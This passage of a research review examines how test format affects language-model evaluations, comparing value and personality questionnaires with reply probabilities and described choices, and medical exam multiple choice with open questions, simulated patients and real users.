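The results for single models are very uncertain, especially for personality. With only five traits, the correlation between unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the models' results ranged from −0.80 to 0.90. The averages are more reliable, and the gap between the first row and the other two was statistically significant.

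Song and colleagues suggest that models recognise what a questionnaire is testing. An item about having "a forgiving nature" obviously concerns agreeableness, and a model trained to be pleasant will tend to claim the trait. When asked which value or trait an item measured, models had average F1 scores from 0.69 to 0.83 on the questionnaires, but only 0.09 on the requests and replies.

To test this explanation, the researchers rewrote the questionnaire items to make their purpose less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The trait being measured accounted for 49% of the variation in a model's ratings on the original personality questionnaire, but only 24% on the rewritten one. For the values questionnaire, the share fell from 53% to 43%, which could be due to chance. Ratings on the rewritten questionnaires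 also agreed better with the reply probabilities. This is good evidence that obvious wording makes models look more consistent than they are, at least in tests of personality.

The reply probabilities have the same weaknesses as cloze reading. The gap remained when Song and colleagues adjusted for length, but if phrasing affects the probabilities much more than values do, the ranking will be mostly noise and will agree poorly with any questionnaire. The replies can't be the whole problem, because human participants' values, as measured by questionnaire, helped predict which replies they identified with.

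The two methods also gave different results for role-play. Song and colleagues told models to answer as, for example, an older or a left-wing person, and compared the resulting changes in the models' values with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.60 for the long values questionnaire and −0.03 for the reply probabilities. On the questionnaires, the shifts were at least three times as large as the differences between real groups, relative to the spread of each profile. Researchers who use a model to imitate survey respondents may therefore get exaggerated versions of them, and the imitation may not extend to how the model answers other requests.

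### Stated values and choices between actions

Like Mahajan and colleagues, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared a values questionnaire with choices in described situations, but their study, *Knowing But Not Doing*, also tested people. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. Two language models wrote a possible action for each of the ten basic values, and the researchers arranged the actions into four-option questions. Ten models and 47 people answered both these questions and the questionnaire.

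The importance of the ten values in the questionnaire correlated with their importance in the chosen actions at 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. With only ten values, this difference is too small to suggest that models are less consistent than people. Both measures were forced choices, so removing the options can't explain why their results differ. The measures differ in whether the respondent rates a value in the abstract or chooses an action in a particular case.

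Huang, Qin and colleagues call this a gap between knowledge and action. When told to pick the action that best reflected a given value, four of the models were right 88.7% of the time on average, so they usually knew which action expressed which value. But the gap could also arise because some actions are better advice. In one case, a mother is upset that her son's father plans to introduce their three-year-old to his new partner without consulting her. The options include insisting on being consulted about all future plans, reminding him of the family's traditions, and proposing a meeting to revisit their agreement. Someone who cares a lot about tradition could still think a meeting is the most sensible step.

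The similarity of the results supports this explanation. The values behind the chosen actions had a correlation of at least 0.99 between every pair of models, and also between the average model and the average person. Such close agreement would be surprising if the choices depended mainly on each model's own priorities, but expected if some options were more sensible than others and nearly all models could identify them.

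The choices between actions were less sensitive to wording than the questionnaire. Across five versions of the prompt, a value's score typically varied by 2.5% of its average in the choices between actions and 9.3% in the questionnaire. So a forced choice can be fairly stable when the situation is specific.

Choosing a described action is different from taking it. None of these experiments studied conduct directly, which would require letting the model act, for instance by managing the mother's messages, and recording what it sent. The preferences between cover letters and the probabilities of replies are closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire is, but in both cases researchers chose the options.

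### When a questionnaire is the better test

One advantage of questionnaires over free text is that thousands of people have already answered them. Libovický could compare each model with 2,596 Americans and 3,036 Chinese people because the World Values Survey had asked them the same questions. Nobody has a similar collection of short essays by representative samples of each country, and grading one would be a large project. The quality of the comparison depends on the protocol, as Mistral's results show, but a researcher can report results from several protocols and see whether the conclusion changes.

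Questionnaire answers are also easier to score, because a rating can be recorded as it is, while a paragraph about abortion has to be read and interpreted. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used three models as judges to classify texts as for, against or neutral. Depending on the pair, two judges agreed on 70% to 78% of the open models' texts, but on only 40% to 58% of the closed models' texts. All three judges were also among the models being tested, though they didn't know which model had written a text, and the effects of wording were similar whichever judge the researchers used. But a judge could still consistently misclassify texts in favour of one side, and if judges with similar training shared that bias, comparing their classifications wouldn't reveal it.

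Free text is not necessarily closer to a model's real opinion either. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, both models contradicted themselves on some statements when the prompt asked for a different kind of text. A model asked for a blog post may also be imitating a blogger, as with the vlog scripts in Trhlik and colleagues' study. Its answer is still useful if people use the model to write such posts.

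Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend matching tests to a particular use and limiting claims to that use. A company that offers a writing assistant should test the essays the assistant writes in response to many wordings of each request. A researcher who wants to know whether a new version of a model has moved away from public opinion can reasonably use a survey, as long as both versions get the same options in the same order and their answers are generated the same way.

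## Medical exam questions compared with consultations

Language models do well on medical exams. For *When AI models take the exam*, five models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, took the final exams of four clinical courses at a Spanish university in 2025. The exams were multiple choice and penalised errors. The models answered every question and consistently beat the median student. But a patient doesn't offer a doctor a list of possible diagnoses, and may not know which symptoms matter. Researchers have therefore tested models under conditions that come closer to a consultation, in steps that each add a new reason for failure:

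| Step | What the model receives | What can lower the score compared with the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Exam question | A full written case and the options | |
| Free response | The same case without options | The model can't compare, eliminate or guess among options |
| Simulated patient | Replies to the model's own questions | Facts are missing or scattered through a conversation |
| Real user | Whatever a person chooses to write | The person leaves out facts or doesn't take up a correct suggestion |

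Only the fall from the first step to the second is an effect of forced choice.

### From a written case to a simulated patient

Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, varied the answer options and the source of the facts separately. Their framework, CRAFT-MD, uses 2,000 short case descriptions (vignettes), 1,800 of them from the medical exam set MedQA. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two open models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral and Llama 2.

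In the simulated consultations, a second language model played the patient, using the vignette as its script. The tested model asked one question at a time until it was ready to give a diagnosis. The researchers then deleted that diagnosis from the transcript and asked for an answer, either with four options or without any. The prompts told the models not to explain their answers, so these results also come without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4's accuracy was:

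| What GPT-4 received | Four options | No options |
|---|---|---|
| The full vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| The patient's first description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |
| The whole conversation | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| The patient's statements, rewritten as one paragraph | 66.9% | 27.2% |

GPT-4's accuracy fell by 33 points when the options were removed from the vignettes. Lucky guesses account for about 6 of those points, since correcting for guessing lowers its score with options from 82% to 76%. They account for nearly all of the drop for Llama 2, the weakest model, which scored 39.5% with options (19% after the correction) and 16.9% without them.

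Some of GPT-4's remaining loss comes from the cases and the grading. Some public vignettes fit several diagnoses once the options were removed, and the models did better without options on skin cases that had only one possible diagnosis. The grading model also gave no credit for replies that named two diagnoses or were more specific than the answer key, such as "Hodgkin's lymphoma" when the key said "lymphoma". Its grades matched a dermatologist's 93% of the time, so grading errors are unlikely to explain most of the loss.

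Dermatologists diagnosed 86% of the skin cases correctly with four options and 87% without options. However, a different dermatologist seems to have taken each version, so this compares two people as well as two formats. Balepur and colleagues cite research in which students found questions harder without options, so the drop in performance isn't unique to language models.

The rest of the table shows that, with options, GPT-4 scored 19 points lower after a conversation than after reading the vignette. Rewriting the patient's statements as a paragraph recovered 4 of those points, which suggests that GPT-4 had some trouble combining facts scattered over many replies. It probably lost the other 15 because it never obtained some of the facts. Dermatologists who reviewed a sample of the conversations found that GPT-4 had gathered the complete relevant history in 71% of them, and Mistral in 9%.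 The instructions may have contributed to these gaps, because they told the models to ask about symptoms, medical history, medication and family history but didn't mention physical examinations or laboratory results, which some vignettes included.

Answer options can also hide the value of asking good questions. When GPT-4 had to give a diagnosis without options, questioning the patient nearly doubled its accuracy, from 13.3% to 26.4%. Accuracy rose by only about a fifth when GPT-4 chose from four options, because it could often pick the right diagnosis after hearing just the patient's first description.

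*A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* applied CRAFT-MD to neurosurgery board questions and also found lower accuracy in conversations than with vignettes. *DxDirector* turned 1,273 US licensing questions into open-ended ones and gave the models only the patient's main complaint at first. The best system, a 7-billion-parameter model built for this kind of diagnosis, answered 50.9% correctly. This test is more realistic than the original exam, but the score doesn't separate the effect of removing the answer options from the effect of withholding facts about the patient.

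### Exam questions without options in newer models

The models in CRAFT-MD date from 2023. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, some of them much newer, on Polish licensing and specialist exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory staff. They left out the largest commercial models because of cost. The exam questions have five options each, and the researchers selected questions that also made sense without the options. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the free-form answers.

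The table compares each model's average on the original exams with its average on the open questions. The middle column applies the correction for guessing.

| Model | With options | With options, corrected for guessing | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 75% | 69% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 72% | 65% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 57% | 45% |
| PLLuM-70B (Polish) | 57% | 46% | 46% |
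| Meditron3-70B (medical) | 56% | 45% | 46% |

Guessing could account for the entire difference between the formats for the last two models, but it accounts for less than half of the difference for Qwen3.5-35B and Llama 3.3. The comparison is rough because the first column covers all the exam questions and the last column covers only those suitable for the open format. Where possible, the researchers' software also restricted the multiple-choice replies to the permitted letters. If the models could write more in their open answers, some may have made up for losing the options by reasoning.

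The open scores are also uncertain because DeepSeek graded more leniently than medical experts. Of 743 open answers graded by both, the experts accepted 220 and DeepSeek accepted 270, a difference of about 7 percentage points. Cohen's kappa between them was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement. A senior physician who examined some of the disagreements found that DeepSeek gave more weight to overlap with the reference answer and often missed errors in additional material. The experts also penalised invented medical terms and poor Polish. If DeepSeek was equally lenient throughout, the true open scores are lower than those in the table.

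Scores with options also depended heavily on the prompt. Meditron3-70B averaged 17% under an earlier protocol whose prompt included a sample answer, and 56% when Lasik and colleagues removed the sample and restricted the replies. For this model, the prompt affected its score far more than the presence of options did.

Other medical studies found a small gap between the formats, or a gap in the other direction. *AI in respiratory care* tested six models on questions based on the GOLD report, a guide to chronic lung disease. Their multiple-choice answers were correct 92.1% of the time, while 83.2% of their open answers were rated high quality, 15.4% moderate and 1.4% low. Whether the models did worse without options depends on how one counts the moderate answers. Questions about a published guideline may also be easier to answer without options than cases that require a diagnosis.

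*Generative AI for Personalized Learning Platforms in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery Education*, a review of research on ear, nose and throat medicine, reports several evaluations in which models did significantly worse on multiple-choice questions than on open ones. But the review distinguishes these from "single-choice" questions, so the models may have had to find several correct options. That would make the questions harder than the usual exam question, which has one correct answer.

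### Replacing the correct option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of these 68 questions using step-by-step reasoning.

DeepSeek's R1 had the smallest drop, from 63 correct answers (93%) to 57 (84%). OpenAI's o3-mini, the other reasoning model, dropped by 16 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest drop, from 81% to 43%, and the remaining three models dropped by between 26 and 37 points. These figures are imprecise because there were so few questions. The 95% interval for R1's drop runs from about 3 to 19 points.

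Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through a case should do equally well on both versions, so a drop in performance suggests that it relies on familiar patterns. They add that a model relying on such patterns would be unreliable in clinics, where unfamiliar cases are common. The evidence for this is weaker than the size of the drops suggests, because the researchers changed the answer options but not the patient's case. A model that can name the right treatment might still pick the closest option, as GPT-5-mini did in Kim and Jung's test. Asking the same 68 questions without options would have shown whether the models could still answer them correctly.

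A good score on such questions can be just as misleading. Lasik and colleagues made the same substitution in some of their questions, and one small medical model, MediPhi, scored higher on the altered Polish exams while the other 20 models scored lower. The researchers traced MediPhi's gain to its tendency to choose "None of the answers is correct".

The other alterations required a model to list every correct statement or answer, with no credit for a partly correct list. With five statements, a model can choose 31 different combinations, so random guessing rarely succeeds. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-122B fell from 77% to an average of 47% across all three kinds of alteration. That drop is much larger than its drop on the open questions, but it comes from making the closed questions harder and doesn't measure the effect of removing the options.

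### Members of the public using a model

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, preprint 2025, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read one or two of ten invented medical scenarios, such as one in which a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They then chose what they thought was the right course of action from five options, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice in their own words.

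The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a Cohere model that can search the internet) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from that list.

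When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. None of the three groups of participants who used these models named a relevant condition in more than 34.5% of cases or chose the right course of action in more than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as these participants and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

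The lack of answer options can't explain the fall from 94.9% to under 35%, because neither the models nor the participants had options when they named conditions. The scoring may have contributed a little. It didn't penalize wrong conditions, so a longer list was more likely to include a right one, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average.

Most of the loss occurred at two stages. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, compared with over 90% when they saw the full scenario. Participants then often left the correct suggestion out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants did only slightly better than that at picking out the correct ones.

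The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. In 16, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. Even small omissions could matter. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. It told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. The second answer was correct because the scenario described bleeding around the brain. Bean and colleagues give this as an example of inconsistent advice, but only the second participant had said that the headache came on suddenly.

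The participants had a written description in front of them, which real patients don't have, and were paid £2.25 to play a part. Someone in real pain might describe it more carefully or be too frightened to do so, so the study could understate or overstate how well people do in actual use. Medical training may not solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model made only marginally better diagnoses than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

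### How well easier tests predicted the results with users

Bean and colleagues also tested the three models on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. For each of the 30 pairs of model and scenario, they compared the model's exam accuracy with the results of the people who had used it. Exam accuracy was higher than users' accuracy at naming conditions in all 30 pairs, and higher than their accuracy at choosing a course of action in 26. In several pairs, the model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The two scores were largely uncorrelated.

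Some of the exam scores are too imprecise to predict anything well. The tinnitus scenario had only six matching questions, so a score near 80% has a standard error of about 16 points. The comparison mainly shows whether exam scores predict which scenarios users will find difficult. With only three models, it can't show whether people would do better with a model that has a higher exam score. The results are still good evidence against using an exam score to estimate how often users will reach the right answer.

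Simulated patients were a better guide to the average result, though not a good one. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participant in 300 conversations:

| Who answers | Names a relevant condition | Chooses the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated participant using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Human participant using a model | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |

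Using a simulated conversation lowered the score for naming conditions by 34 points, and replacing the simulated participant with a person lowered it by at least 26 more. The simulated conversation didn't lower the score for choosing an action. The simulated participants also varied much less than people did. In 26 of the 30 pairs, they chose the right action either every time or never. Their results for a scenario only weakly predicted how often people would choose the right action, and didn't predict at all how often people would name a relevant condition. CRAFT-MD's simulated patients could therefore also be easier to help than real ones.

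The participants used the models between August and October 2024, before most reasoning models were available. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but are unsure whether people using those models will also do better.
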